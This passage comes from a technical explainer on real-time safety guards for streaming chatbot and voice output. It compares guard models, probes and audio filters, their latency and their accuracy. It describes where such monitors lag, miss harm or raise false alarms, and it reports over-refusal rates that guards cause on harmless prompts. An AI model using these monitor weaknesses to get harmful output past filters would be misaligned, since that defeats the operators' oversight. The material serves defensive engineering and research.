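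If the ratio is between 1 and 2, about one more token gets out before the service can stop. If it is between 2 and 3, about two more get out. A slur or the last digits of a telephone number may fit in one or two tokens.

This calculation assumes that the guard starts work on each token as soon as it appears. A guard with a ratio above 1 falls behind if it judges every token in turn. With a ratio of 1.5, it would have judged only about 107 tokens by the time the model had written 160. The service would then have to slow the text to the guard's speed, let the guard skip some tokens, or show the user more and more unchecked text.

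The largest guard only just keeps up with the smaller generator because the two models are the same size and do similar work per token. A service that generates text with a small, fast model therefore needs an even smaller guard. A large generator leaves much more time per token, so the operator can use a bigger guard. For the 50-tokens-a-second model in the earlier example, the ratios would run from 0.12 to about 0.48.

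The ratio measures only how quickly the guard reaches each decision. A guard may quickly classify a sentence as safe several times before it has processed enough of it to detect the problem. In most of their accuracy tests, Kavumba and colleagues also required two unsafe decisions in a row before they counted an alarm, to avoid reacting to a momentary error. That rule delays the alarm by at least one token, however fast the guard is.

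### Speaking takes longer than writing

Speech is much slower than text generation, which helps a text-first voice system. The 160-token reply is about 120 words long. At 150 words a minute, it takes 48 seconds to say, which is 15 times as long as the 3.2 seconds the model needs to write it.

The first ten-token sentence takes about three seconds to say. If the software releases it at 0.236 seconds and speech begins immediately, the voice finishes it at about 3.24 seconds. By then the model has written the whole reply and the guard has had time to check all of it.

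The software could therefore check the first sentence alone, start speaking, and check the entire reply before starting the second sentence. The operator could also use a much slower guard for later sentences. The voice would never have to pause as long as each check took less than three seconds, which is about 80 times as long as SentGuard needs.

The first sentence is the hardest to filter. The listener is waiting in silence, the model has written nothing else, and every processing step adds directly to the delay. A shorter opening gets through sooner but gives the filter less text to check.

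Even here, a fast guard is only a small part of the wait. Voice-Light's speech synthesiser typically took 444 ms to produce its first sound after receiving its first word, about 12 times as long as one SentGuard check. An operator who wants a quicker agent will usually gain more by speeding up the synthesiser or silence detection than by removing the filter.

On-screen text gives a filter less time if the service displays it as fast as the model writes it. At 50 tokens a second, the next sentence is ready in 0.2 seconds, and the user can skip straight to its end. A chat service could slow the display to a comfortable reading speed and use the extra time for checks, though users who skim would notice. A speech-to-speech model may also leave less time than a text-first system, because it does not necessarily finish a written reply before speaking.

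### What laboratory timings leave out

Both sets of guard timings come from controlled conditions. Yu and colleagues replayed finished replies as if a model were writing them, and calculated the delays from average speeds. Kavumba and colleagues used Nvidia H100s, which are expensive data-centre chips, and timed the models after they had processed 1,024 tokens, to exclude start-up time. They expect specialised software to speed up both the guards and the generators. In a live service, other factors would slow them down.

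One is the network, because a company that rents its guard over the internet has to send the text out and wait for an answer. In the negotiation test, a round trip to the entry point of OpenAI's service took about 42 ms, which is longer than a SentGuard check. Adding it to each check raises D from 36 to 78 ms. The parallel schedule would still keep up at 50 tokens a second, but it would fall behind above about 128 tokens a second instead of 278. A guard that judges every token would be affected more, because two or three tokens would appear during each round trip.

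Software that measures its own speed tends to overlook such delays. Popoca Moran and colleagues found that the delay Pipecat measured was 9% shorter than the listener's actual wait, and the delay LiveKit measured was 22% shorter. The two agents were almost equally fast by their own measurements, but the listener waited nearly half a second longer for LiveKit. A filter's timer could also understate the wait if it starts when the text reaches the guard and stops when the guard produces a label.

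Queueing delays are harder to predict. A guard that handles one check at a time and takes 36 ms for each can do about 28 a second. A reply generated at 50 tokens a second needs five checks a second, so one copy of the guard can serve at most five users at once. Real systems process several checks together, which raises the limit but can make each check slower. As a service approaches its limit, checks start to wait for one another, and a check that took 36 ms in the laboratory may take several times as long.

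OpenAI had a similar problem with the system behind GPT-Live. In *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, Uberti and Malkani (2026) describe how the company sent a small but growing share of real voice sessions to the new system while users still heard the old one. A supporting component reached its limit earlier than expected from load tests, and requests piled up behind it. Long sessions strained memory, and users far from the servers had extra delays at several points. Short laboratory tests had rarely revealed these problems.

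An operator could test a filter in the same way, by running it on live conversations without letting it block anything. This would show how long the slowest checks take, which the average times in both guard papers do not show. A filter that normally takes 36 ms but occasionally takes two seconds would have a low average time but still cause silences that callers would hear.

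## How can a guard model judge a sentence before it is finished?

A guard fast enough for live output can still make mistakes, because it may have to judge a sentence before the chatbot produces the words that would show whether it is harmful. The user's question often, but not always, shows how an opening such as "You can kill it by" is likely to end. A reply can also start out harmless and turn harmful later, as when a chatbot explains why an insult is offensive and then begins to use it.

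Some streaming guards look for the point where the text becomes harmful, while others estimate whether it is about to. Both must be trained on unfinished text, but few datasets include unfinished text with suitable labels.

### One label for a whole reply

Most safety datasets give each complete reply a single label. Kavumba and colleagues point out that copying this label onto every fragment of a reply would mark words such as "I" and "The" as unsafe, because many harmful replies begin with them.

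A developer could also train the guard only on complete replies, but it may then catch fewer harmful replies early. When Yu and colleagues trained SentGuard, their sentence-by-sentence guard, this way, it caught 61.3% of harmful replies in the public test set WildGuardTest within the first two sentences. Adding partial replies to the training data raised this to 88.7%.

People could mark the exact token at which each reply becomes harmful, but this is slow, and the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* acknowledges that people often disagree about which token it is. Developers have therefore looked for ways to produce the labels automatically or do without them.

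### Running an ordinary guard again and again

An operator could avoid special training by repeatedly running a guard built for complete text as the reply grows. The Qwen team simulated this by running its ordinary guard on all the text so far after every 32 tokens.

If the guard rereads the reply from the start every 32 tokens, it reads 32 tokens of a 160-token reply, then 64, 96, 128 and 160. The total is 480 tokens, three times the length of the reply. In general, k checks require reading 32 × k(k + 1)/2 tokens. A reply ten times as long needs 50 checks and 40,800 tokens of reading, 85 times as much. Qwen's streaming guard reads each token once, so its running time grew almost in proportion to the length of the reply.

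A guard can avoid much of the repeated work by storing its calculations for text it has already read. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard at the AI company Anthropic that judges each new batch of tokens together with the conversation before it. The paper reports that storing calculations in this way keeps the extra computation manageable.

A guard trained on complete replies can also misjudge fragments. Yu and colleagues tested the largest Qwen3Guard models on replies from five test sets as the text grew. Averaged over the five, the ordinary version wrongly flagged 18.5% of safe replies at some point, and the streaming version 9.3%. The ordinary version also caught more of the harmful replies within two sentences, 78% against 70%, so part of the difference was that it flagged replies more readily. Its error rate on safe replies was highest,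 at 45%, when the replies included the model's written reasoning.

### How Qwen finds the first unsafe token

The ordinary Qwen3Guard generates its verdict as text. Qwen3Guard-Stream, which the team described in October 2025, instead uses two small classifiers, called heads, attached to the model's last layer. One head classifies the user's prompt and the other classifies the reply.

For each token, the last layer produces a list of numbers, h, which carries information about that token and everything before it. A head turns h into a verdict in three calculations:

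- x = LayerNorm(W₁h)
- severity = softmax(W₂x)
- category = softmax(W₃x)

W₁, W₂ and W₃ are tables of weights set during training. LayerNorm rescales the numbers to a standard range, and softmax turns scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The severity is one of Qwen3Guard's usual three labels, and the category is the kind of harm. The prompt head classifies the user's message once, when the message ends, while the reply head classifies the reply again at every token.

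To train the reply head, the team needed a label for every token. It produced these labels from whole-reply labels in five steps:

1. The software takes a reply with the label "unsafe" or "controversial" and cuts it off after a particular token.
2. Several language models each continue the fragment, which gives a range of possible endings.
3. The ordinary Qwen3Guard judges each completed version. The fragment fails this test if at least 85% of the versions come out as unsafe or controversial. The team chose 85% because it agreed well with human judgements in early experiments.
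4. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, judges the fragment alone, with instructions not to guess what comes next.
5. The first token at which the fragment fails both tests marks the start of the harm. That token and all later ones get the reply's original label, and all earlier ones count as safe.

Suppose a reply reads "Everyone from that village is a thief." Given only "Everyone from that village is", the language models might write about a festival or a football team, and perhaps 30% of the endings would be insulting. Once "thief" is included, nearly all the completions would be insulting, and the judge model would also classify the fragment itself as insulting. The label would therefore change from safe to unsafe at "thief".

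The judge model passes fragments that are harmless in themselves but very likely to lead to harm. If a user asks for a cruel joke and the reply begins "Sure, here's one:", 90% of the endings might be offensive. The fragment would fail the 85% test, but the judge would pass it because the words themselves are harmless. Without the judge, the guard would learn to treat "Sure, here's one:" as unsafe, even in reply to a request for a recipe.

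In use, the guard flags a reply only if it labels two tokens in a row as unsafe or controversial. Kavumba and colleagues adopted this rule for their own tests. The rule should seldom make the guard miss harmful content, because the training labels mark every token as unsafe from the first harmful one to the end of the reply. A guard that correctly labels one token should therefore label the next one unsafe too.

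### How accurate and how prompt it is

The Qwen team tested the ordinary and streaming versions on the same datasets, and the streaming version's F1 score was about two points lower on average. On English replies, the largest model scored 83.9 with the complete text and 81.1 when streaming.

The team attributes the gap to missing context and to the streaming version's simpler design. Missing context cannot explain the whole gap, because the streaming version also did worse on prompts, which it reads in full. On English prompts, the largest model's score fell from 90.0 to 88.3. On a multilingual set of prompts, the smallest model's score fell from 74.8 to 64.4. An operator who serves many languages on cheap hardware could lose far more than two points.

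The team also tested whether the guard flags unsafe text at the right time. People marked the first unsafe sentence in each of 813 harmful replies. In nearly 86% of the replies, the first token the guard flagged was in that sentence.

This test was easier than it sounds. Kavumba and colleagues used the same replies and found that the unsafe sentence came first in 91% of them. A guard that flagged the opening words of every reply would have scored 91%, with no penalty for false alarms, because the set contains no harmless replies.

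Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a finer measure in *NExT-Guard*. People marked the first harmful token in 300 replies, chosen because the harmful part was easy to locate. Qwen's largest streaming guard tended to flag the reply before that token. Both findings can be true, because a flag on the third word of a harmful first sentence is in the right sentence but may still come before the first harmful token.

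Fang and colleagues think the guard was reacting to individual keywords. An early alarm does no damage when the reply is about to turn harmful, but a guard that reacts to keywords will also interrupt harmless replies that contain the same words.

Reasoning text, which many recent models write before they answer, was harder for the guard to judge. It is often made up of loose, unfinished sentences. In 66.8% of 569 samples with reasoning, the guard detected the unsafe content within the first 128 tokens, which is nearly 100 words or about 40 seconds of speech. This delay matters less if the operator hides the reasoning from the audience, because the guard then has until the answer begins.

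### Waiting for the end of a sentence

SentGuard has an easier task at each check because it waits until the model has finished a short sentence. To train it, Yu and colleagues built StreamSafe, a dataset of 62,000 complete and partial conversations.

The team cut replies at punctuation marks and labelled each fragment based on the text up to that point. They took more fragments from around the point where a reply first became unsafe, because the guard's verdict has to change there. Each label also recorded what the reply was doing, how strong the evidence of harm was and which kinds of harm were involved.

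SentGuard first learned to judge complete conversations, then trained on a mixture of complete and partial ones. Like the ordinary Qwen3Guard, it generates its verdict as text, so each check takes more computation than it would for a guard with a classification head. It offsets this by checking only about once every ten tokens.

Across five test sets, SentGuard caught an average of 90.5% of harmful replies within two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.41% of safe replies. Qwen's largest streaming guard caught 70% and wrongly flagged 9.3%. One of the five sets was StreamSafe's own test portion, which gave SentGuard an advantage because its training data was very similar. Without that set, SentGuard's average catch rate was 91%, and that of Qwen's guard rose to 78%.

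The two-sentence measure counts from the start of the reply rather than from the start of the harm, so a guard gets credit for flagging a harmful reply before anything harmful has appeared. The false positive rate is a partial check on this, because a guard that flags too readily will also stop safe replies.

### Forecasting the rest of the reply

Kavumba and colleagues trained StreamGuard to predict how harmful the rest of a reply is likely to be, so it can flag the reply before the text itself becomes harmful.

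StreamGuard's training also used sampled continuations, but differently from Qwen's. Four language models each wrote four endings for a fragment. Qwen's largest ordinary guard then scored the 16 completed replies for harm, and the average became the training target. If 12 of the endings scored 1 and four scored 0, StreamGuard would learn to output 0.75 for that fragment. Qwen's method would label the fragment "safe" given the same scores, because 75% is below its threshold.

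Common openings such as "The" get low targets because most replies that start with them end harmlessly. "You can kill it by" would get a low target after a question about a frozen program and a much higher one after a threat against a neighbour.

On six sets of replies, the largest StreamGuard had an average F1 of 81.9. The largest streaming Qwen3Guard scored 80.4, and the middle-sized one scored 81.0. Qwen's ordinary guard, which was given the complete replies, scored 83.6. On the 813 harmful replies from Qwen's timing test, StreamGuard flagged 92.6% by the end of the first unsafe sentence and missed 4.9% entirely, compared with 89.9% and 7.9% for the streaming Qwen3Guard.

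The developers also tried using the highest or lowest of the 16 scores as the target instead of the average. The false positive rates in this table come from harmless replies that closely resemble harmful ones.

| Training target | Harmful replies flagged in time | Harmless replies wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 95.1% | 6.8% |
| Average score | 92.6% | 4.5% |
| Lowest score | 82.5% | 4.1% |

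Using the highest score means that one bad ending in 16 is enough to make a fragment look dangerous. The guard learns to intervene sooner, but it also stops more replies that would have turned out fine. The operator of a children's toy might accept this tradeoff, but the maker of a crime game probably would not.

The forecast also depends on which models wrote the endings. When Kavumba and colleagues used only a small Llama model to write them, StreamGuard flagged 93.8% of the harmful replies in time, compared with 85.9% when they used only a small Qwen model. A carefully trained chatbot may safely finish an awkward opening that another model would have continued harmfully, so a forecast based on other models' endings can overestimate the risk.

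The training targets belong to pieces of text rather than to numbered tokens, so they can be reused for model families that divide text into tokens differently. Kavumba and colleagues reused them to train a small guard based on Google's Gemma 3, which scored an F1 of 81.3 on the same six sets.

### Reading the generating model's activity

All of these guards read the words again from the beginning with a separate model. A probe can skip this by using the activations that the generating model has already computed. In its simplest streaming form, a linear probe calculates the probability of harm at token t as:

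p = σ(w · aₜ + b)

Here aₜ is the list of activations for that token, w is a list of learned weights and b is a learned constant. The function σ converts any score into a probability, and a score of 0 gives 50%. The activations can come from one layer of the model or from several joined.

Running a probe takes very little computation. A probe that reads 10,000 activations needs about 20,000 multiplications and additions per token. A separate guard model with 4 billion parameters needs roughly two operations per parameter, or 8 billion per token.

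Cunningham and colleagues had only one label for each exchange between a user and the model, so their probe had the same problem as every other streaming guard. They changed its training in two ways.

One way to reduce false alarms is to average the probe's scores over a sliding window of recent tokens. Suppose the window covers 16 tokens, and one of them gets a score of 10 by mistake while the other 15 get −2. On its own, the mistaken score would give a harm probability above 99.9%. The average score is −1.25, which gives 22%, so the probe would not raise an alarm.

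Averaging can also delay a correct alarm. If the harmless tokens score −2 and the harmful ones score 4, a live system that averaged this way would need six harmful tokens, or four to five words, before the average rose above 0.

The second change was to the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. An ordinary loss would count every token equally, so in a harmful exchange it would penalize the probe for scoring the opening as harmless. Cunningham and colleagues used a loss that gives the most weight to the tokens with the highest harm scores.

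In a harmful exchange with three positions, the probe might score the start −2, the middle 0 and the end 3. A softmax over these scores would give the start less than 1% of the weight, the middle about 5% and the end about 95%. Training therefore strengthens the probe's response to the harmful ending and barely changes its score for the opening. The probe can still classify the opening as harmless with high confidence, even though the whole exchange is labeled "harmful".

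In a harmless exchange, the same weighting also helps, because it applies most of the correction to the token with the highest score, the one most likely to cause a false alarm.

On a fixed collection of attacks, these probes performed about as well as small separate classifiers. Combining a probe with a separate classifier worked better than either alone, apparently because they detect different things. Anthropic's finished system screens all traffic with a probe and sends suspicious exchanges to a combined probe and classifier. It uses about an eighth as much computation as a similar two-stage system without probes.

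### Giving a probe a memory

A linear probe has no memory of its own beyond any averaging. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Kelp*, added one. Their system, from the Chinese company Alibaba, also reads the generating model's activations, but it keeps a running record of the evidence so far. After each token it updates the record as follows:

new record = (1 − z) × old record + z × new evidence

Kelp recalculates z, a value between 0 and 1, each time. Strong signs of harm should raise z, so that the record changes quickly. When a token is ambiguous, z should stay low, so that most of the old record remains. Kelp's record also contains a summary of the user's prompt at the start of each reply.

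Li and colleagues had labels only for whole replies, so they made assumptions about how harm develops within a reply. They trained Kelp to treat the first ten tokens of every reply as safe and the last ten as matching the reply's label. For the tokens in between, they penalised frequent changes in its verdict and drops in its harm score after a rise.

These rules raised Kelp's F1 on replies to WildGuard prompts from 50.9 to 83.3 when a flag on any token counted. When only the judgment at the final token counted, F1 barely changed, from 84.3 to 84.6. On another dataset, S-Eval, the full system scored 92.5 when any flag counted.

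The assumption about the first ten tokens suits chatbots, which often begin with a polite phrase, better than it suits a quick-witted game character, whose first three words could easily include an insult.

Kelp has 20 million parameters and added 0.42 ms per token in the developers' tests. Generating 1,024 tokens took 23.1 seconds with Kelp and 22.7 without it.

The main disadvantage is that each copy of Kelp has to fit the model it reads. Li and colleagues had ten models write their own replies to test prompts, because older datasets contain text from other models. A version for Qwen3-8B worked nearly as well when trained on replies from a larger model in the same family, but noticeably worse when trained on replies from a Llama model. Training on a mixture of several models' replies made up much of the difference, so a developer could start with a probe trained that way and adjust it later.

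### Reading activity inside the guard

A company that rents its generating model usually can't see that model's activations, but it can run its own guard model and inspect the guard's activations, as Fang and colleagues do in NExT-Guard. They reason that an ordinary guard must build up evidence of harm as it processes the text, even though it normally classifies the text only at the end.

The activations are hard to interpret because each number in them can contribute to many concepts. NExT-Guard separates these concepts with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that converts the activations into a much longer list of features. Only a few features are active at any moment, and many correspond to a recognisable idea, such as violence.

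To find the useful features, the team compared safe and unsafe samples. For each sample, it recorded the highest value that each feature reached, then gave the feature this score:

s = (unsafe average − safe average) / (unsafe spread + safe spread)

The spread is the standard deviation of the values. A feature scores well if it is consistently strong in unsafe text and weak in safe text. NExT-Guard normally keeps the 32 highest-scoring features. At each new token, it multiplies each feature's value by the feature's score, adds up the results and stops the reply if the total passes a threshold.

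Fang and colleagues call the method "training-free", which is true only in a limited sense. It needs no token labels and does not retrain the guard, but it does need a trained autoencoder, and it uses labels for whole samples to choose features.

NExT-Guard averaged an F1 of 84.3 on three sets of replies, compared with 77.0 for the best competing streaming model, a version of Qwen3Guard, but nearly all of that lead comes from one set.

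| Test set | NExT-Guard | Best streaming rival |
|---|---|---|
| SafeRLHF | 88.8 | 63.7 |
| BeaverTails | 81.2 | 84.6 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 82.9 | 82.7 |

Without SafeRLHF, the rival would be ahead by 1.6 points on average. The ordinary guard underlying NExT-Guard scored only 63.2 on SafeRLHF, so the method gained more than 25 points there, while it lost points on the other two sets. This may be because its threshold happened to suit the way SafeRLHF's compilers separated safe from unsafe. The overall average is weak evidence that the method would be better on other data.

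### A second check after each flag

The other methods act on a flag immediately or after one more token. *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the flag to start a slower check. The paper gives the example of the word "overdose", which can trigger an alarm even when the sentence is about preventing an overdose.

FreoStream first checks the reply with Qwen's smallest streaming guard. When that guard flags a token, a second version of the same model writes a short prediction of how the reply will continue. It then reasons about the text so far and the prediction before giving its own verdict. FreoStream blocks the reply only if both checks find it unsafe.

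The developers tested FreoStream on sensitive but harmless prompts, with GPT-4o writing the replies. Qwen's small guard alone led to wrongful refusals in 28.4% of cases, and FreoStream reduced this to 7.2%. With DeepSeek-R1 instead of GPT-4o, the rate fell from 19.4% to 9.4%. When the developers removed the second check in the GPT-4o test, the rate rose back to 28.7%, so the improvement came from that check.

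A larger guard would also have helped. Qwen's biggest streaming guard, which has 8 billion parameters, had a wrongful refusal rate of 11.4% in the GPT-4o test without a second check. Each of FreoStream's two models has about 0.6 billion parameters.

The second check can cancel a false alarm but cannot catch anything the first guard missed, so the team also retrained the first guard to get better at spotting disguised harm.

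The generating model keeps writing while the second check runs. If the check writes 200 tokens of reasoning in one second, a model that writes 50 tokens a second would add 50 tokens to the reply in that time. The service must either hold those tokens back or show them before determining whether they are safe. The developers found that FreoStream's total running time was close to that of Qwen's guard alone, but a total over many replies is a poor measure of the wait after a single flag.

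### Choosing between them

All seven methods use the reply so far and can take the user's question into account. They differ in how soon they can act and in whether they need access to the generating model's internals.

| Method | When it can act | What it judges | Access to the generating model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | After two flagged tokens | Whether the text is already harmful | Not needed |
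| SentGuard | At the end of each short sentence | Whether the text is already harmful | Not needed |
| StreamGuard | After two flagged tokens, sometimes before the harm | How harmful the likely endings are | Not needed |
| Linear probe | When the score over recent tokens is high enough | The generating model's activations | Needed |
| Kelp | At any token | The generating model's activations and a record of earlier evidence | Needed |
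| NExT-Guard | At any token | Features inside a separate guard | Not needed |
| FreoStream | After a flag and a written second check | The text and a predicted ending | Not needed |

An operator that runs its own generating model can add a probe with almost no extra computation, so it has little reason to leave one out, even if it also uses a separate guard. An operator that rents its model has to choose among the other methods. It gains little from checking every token if it already holds text back until the end of each sentence, as a text-first voice system easily can. Token-by-token checks are more useful when the service displays text as soon as the model writes it.

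The published scores are a poor guide to which method is most accurate. Nearly all come from the methods' developers, who also chose the test sets and ran most of the rival systems. Scores for the same guard can also vary widely between papers. Qwen's largest ordinary guard has an F1 on SafeRLHF of 70.5 in Qwen's own report, 93.2 in tests by Yu and colleagues and 63.2 in tests by Fang and colleagues, probably because they used different samples, labels or settings. A gap of one or two points between methods in different papers therefore means very little.

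StreamGuard, NExT-Guard and FreoStream also all depend on Qwen's guard models. StreamGuard learned from the verdicts of one, NExT-Guard reads the internal state of one, and FreoStream started from one and used another to label its training data. If Qwen's guards tend to overlook a particular kind of harm, all three methods could miss it too, and an operator who combined them for extra safety would gain less than expected.

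## What changes when the output is speech?

Streaming guards work on text, which a text-first voice system always has. A speech-to-speech model produces sound directly, so its operator needs another way to check the words and may also need to check the voice.

### Text first, or straight to sound

The original ChatGPT Voice was a text-first system, in which a speech recogniser turned the user's words into text for the language model. In this design, a filter can check the exact words of the reply before they reach the synthesiser, and it usually has time to spare after the first sentence.

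OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) explains that the company moved away from this design because replies were slow and stilted, and information could get lost between the three models. Its next system, Advanced Voice Mode, used a single speech-to-speech model but still waited for the user to fall silent before replying. GPT-Live, which replaced it in July 2026, is "full-duplex", meaning it can listen and speak at the same time. It decides many times a second whether to talk, keep listening or interrupt.

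An operator can filter a speech-to-speech model's output by checking a transcript that the system produces alongside the speech, by transcribing the sound and checking that text, or by checking the sound directly.

Switching to a speech-to-speech model also affects the filter on the user's input. In a text-first system, the guard and the generating model receive the same transcript of the user's speech. If the recogniser drops the word that made a request dangerous, neither receives it. A speech-to-speech model processes the original sound, so it may recognise the word even when it is missing from the transcript the guard checks.

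### Reading a parallel transcript

Some speech models write text while they speak. A filter can read this text with almost no extra delay, but the text has to match the speech and arrive early enough to be useful.

*Liberating LLM Capabilities in Full-Duplex Speech Models* (2026) describes a model that gives a spoken answer and a separate written one, and acknowledges that the two may contradict each other. On an English safety test, the model scored 96.8 when writing and 81.6 when only speaking. On a Chinese one, it scored 96.8 and 80.8. These figures suggest that a filter should not treat a safe written answer as proof that the spoken one is safe. They do not measure transcription errors, because the written answer was never meant to be a transcript.

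Even a real transcript can be wrong. In December 2025, a developer who had connected OpenAI's speech-to-speech model to telephone calls complained on the company's forum that transcripts contained text that seemed to come from other people's sessions. The post, *Realtime API - Transcript returns other users' data*, lists fragments of a role-playing game and of unrelated computer code. This is one unconfirmed report, and the model may have invented the text. Either way, a filter applied to that transcript would have checked words the caller never heard.

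Timing is also a problem with a full-duplex model, because the user and the model talk over each other. Uberti and Malkani write that parts of OpenAI's safety infrastructure still work on separate user and assistant messages, as in a text chat. A server therefore has to divide the continuous conversation into messages, using partial transcripts and the timing of the speech to identify who is speaking. The newest message's text, timing and speaker can change as more sound arrives. The server finalises the message once one speaker has been speaking for long enough.

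A filter that acts on the provisional text can react sooner, but it may be responding to misheard words or attributing them to the wrong speaker. If it waits for the final text, the listener has probably already heard the sentence. OpenAI keeps both versions. It displays the provisional one in the app and uses the final one for its analytics records. Uberti and Malkani do not specify which one the safety systems use.

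They explain that the sound travels on its own fast path, which keeps the conversation smooth because a slow tool or other supporting service cannot interrupt it. But a slow safety check that runs outside that path cannot hold the sound back either, so the listener may hear some of the words before the check finishes.

### Transcribing the sound first

An operator without a reliable parallel transcript can make one by transcribing the model's speech. According to *Protect* (2025), a paper on filters for businesses, most existing audio moderation systems work this way.

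*VoiceSHIELD-Small* (Ranjan, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) estimates the delay from transcribing speech and then checking the text. Transcription with a small version of OpenAI's Whisper recogniser takes 180 to 220 ms, and the text check takes another 50 to 100 ms. These add up to 230 to 320 ms, although the paper gives the total as 250 to 320. The researchers work at a company called Emvo, and their own system screens what callers say to a voice agent. Checking what the agent says back would require the same transcription and text check.

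The filter can add much more than a third of a second, because the recogniser cannot start on a word until the sound of that word exists. A full-duplex model has to keep reacting to the user, so it has little reason to produce speech far ahead of playback. Suppose it produces sound exactly as fast as the listener hears it, and the filter holds each short sentence until it has checked all of it. A sentence of seven or eight words takes about three seconds to say, so the filter would add about 3.3 seconds. The GPT-Live agent in the freight negotiation test already kept listeners waiting 2.44 seconds, so the typical wait would rise to about 5.7 seconds, well beyond the four that people tolerate.

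The operator could check half-second pieces instead, which would add about 0.8 seconds and bring the wait to 3.2 seconds. But each piece would contain only one or two words, so the filter would again be judging unfinished sentences. The delay would also apply to everything the model said, including the "mhmm" meant to show it is listening, which could easily sound like an interruption if it arrived 0.8 seconds late.

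A speech-to-speech model that waits for its turn gives the operator more time to check its output. If the model can generate sound faster than the sound plays, the operator can check later sentences while the listener hears the first one, much as in a text-first system.

Transcription also introduces errors. Ranjan and colleagues put the typical word error rate on noisy speech at 8% to 12%, counting wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken. At a rate of 10%, and if errors are independent, a sentence of seven or eight words is slightly more likely than not to contain an error. Most errors are trivial, but Ranjan and colleagues give the example of a recogniser that writes "transfer 100" when the speaker said "transfer 1000".

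An AI voice should be easier to transcribe than a caller in a busy restaurant, because the operator can take the sound straight from the model, before a telephone line or a room degrades it. The transcription error rate for the AI's speech is therefore probably lower than 8%.

VoiceSHIELD-Small classifies speech without waiting for the transcript. It uses Whisper, which has an encoder that turns sound into lists of numbers and a decoder that turns those numbers into words. VoiceSHIELD averages the encoder's numbers over the whole recording and passes the result to a small classifier while the decoder writes the transcript. Classification takes 90 to 120 ms on a mid-range graphics chip and 45 to 60 ms on a faster one.

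In a test on 947 recordings, the filter caught 293 of 300 malicious ones and wrongly flagged one of 647 safe ones. Four of the seven it missed had heavy background noise, and two lasted less than two seconds. The wrongly flagged recording had two people talking at once, one with a non-native accent.

The test conditions were easy. Voice actors recorded the clips in English in a studio, and the safe and malicious clips were very different: a typical safe clip was a request for a timer, while a typical malicious one was a demand for a password. Ranjan and colleagues did not run an ordinary transcript filter on the same clips, so it is unclear whether using the audio improved accuracy.

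Averaging over a whole recording would also cause problems for a filter on the model's own speech, because a half-second insult makes up about 6% of the average in an eight-second recording. VoiceSHIELD also classifies complete recordings, so it would need changes before it could interrupt a sentence.

### What a transcript leaves out

Even a perfect transcript contains only the words. Four other things can make speech harmful or embarrassing, and the evidence for them is uneven.

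**Tone.** "I'm sure you did your best" can be comforting or cruel, and a children's toy could read an ordinary sentence in a seductive voice. A transcript doesn't record the difference. Researchers have begun to include tone in their tests, but mostly as a variation that filters should cope with. To train a filter, *Protect* turned labelled text into synthetic speech with varied emotion, speed, accent and speaking style, and added background noise to some clips. The aim was for the filter to work equally well on all of them. This presumably teaches it to treat a sentence the same whether the speaker sounds happy or angry, but an operator worried about tone would need it to tell the two apart.

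*LALM-as-a-Judge* (2026) comes closer. It took synthetic conversations in which every turn had an emotion label, had GPT-4o rewrite one turn to be unsafe, and synthesised speech for the new turn with a suitable emotion. It then gave audio-language models, which can process both sound and text, the recording, the transcript or both, and asked for a safety score from 0 to 1. Comparing the scores can show whether hearing the conversation helps a judge. But the harm was always in the rewritten words, so the test cannot measure how well a judge detects harm that comes only from the delivery.

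**Harmless text can sound offensive when spoken.** A synthesiser can mispronounce a name, or say a foreign word that resembles a slur in the listener's language. For instance, a common Mandarin filler word sounds like a racial slur to many English speakers. This can happen even in a text-first system, because the text itself is harmless and passes the filter. The disputed Darth Vader clip from Fortnite may be a related case, though Epic never fully explained it.

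It is unclear how often such accidents happen. An operator could transcribe the synthesised speech and look for words that weren't in the original text. But speech recognisers use context to choose between words that sound alike, so the transcript might contain the innocent word from the original text even when the audience hears an offensive one. Comparing the sounds themselves with a list of offensive words might work better, though it would also raise more false alarms.

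A synthesiser normally uses whichever voice its operator selected. A speech-to-speech model generates the voice together with the words, so the output can also change to somebody else's voice. The *GPT‑4o System Card* (OpenAI, 2024), published for the model behind Advanced Voice Mode, lists unauthorised voice generation first among the main risks to evaluate and reduce.

In ChatGPT, GPT-Live has a set of predefined voices and safeguards against imitating real people. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) reports that the model complied with company policy by default when testers tried voice cloning and impersonation. OpenAI therefore concentrated on other risks, such as sexual content and emotional reliance. In September 2026, OpenAI opened GPT-Live-1 to developers and offered custom voices, so the right voice now varies by product.

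An operator that knows which voice its character should have can check for the wrong one with a fairly simple method. Software can turn a stretch of speech into a list of numbers that describes the voice and compare it with a recording of the approved voice, without identifying whose voice the wrong one is. Since 31 July, OpenAI has also put an inaudible watermark in supported GPT-Live audio. The watermark cannot stop an imitation, but it can help show afterwards that a clip came from an AI.

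A transcript may omit sounds that aren't words, such as a scream or a sexual moan. The best evidence on these sounds comes from AudioGuard, a filter designed to judge both the words and the rest of the audio.

### AudioGuard

Kang, Fang and Li (2026), in *AudioGuard*, began with the published rules of more than 20 platforms that carry audio, including Spotify, Zoom, Discord and Twitch. From these rules and their own attempts to make audio systems misbehave, the University of Illinois team identified four kinds of threat:

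- harmful sounds other than speech, such as gunfire, screams and sexual sounds
- imitation of real people and misuse of voice cloning
- combinations of voice and content, such as a child's voice saying something sexual
- harmful words, in any of 17 languages

A service might screen what a user says to an AI, check a recording before cloning the voice in it, or check synthetic speech before delivering it. A voice agent may need to filter both the user's speech and its own.

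AudioGuard divides the work between two components that run in parallel.

1. **SoundGuard** judges the sound wave. An existing model that can tell voices apart converts the sound into numbers, and a small classifier scores them. The classifier can recognise more than 6,000 public figures, children's voices and several kinds of harmful sound.

2. **ContentGuard** judges the words. The largest version of Whisper transcribes the speech, and a small language model called TextGuard classifies the transcript as safe or as one of 15 kinds of harm, such as fraud, harassment or misinformation.

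A set of rules then combines the scores. Each rule lists some sound scores, s, and content scores, c, each with its own threshold, τ. The rule applies only if every score on its list reaches its threshold:

s₁ ≥ τ₁ and s₂ ≥ τ₂ and … and c₁ ≥ τ₁′ and c₂ ≥ τ₂′ and …

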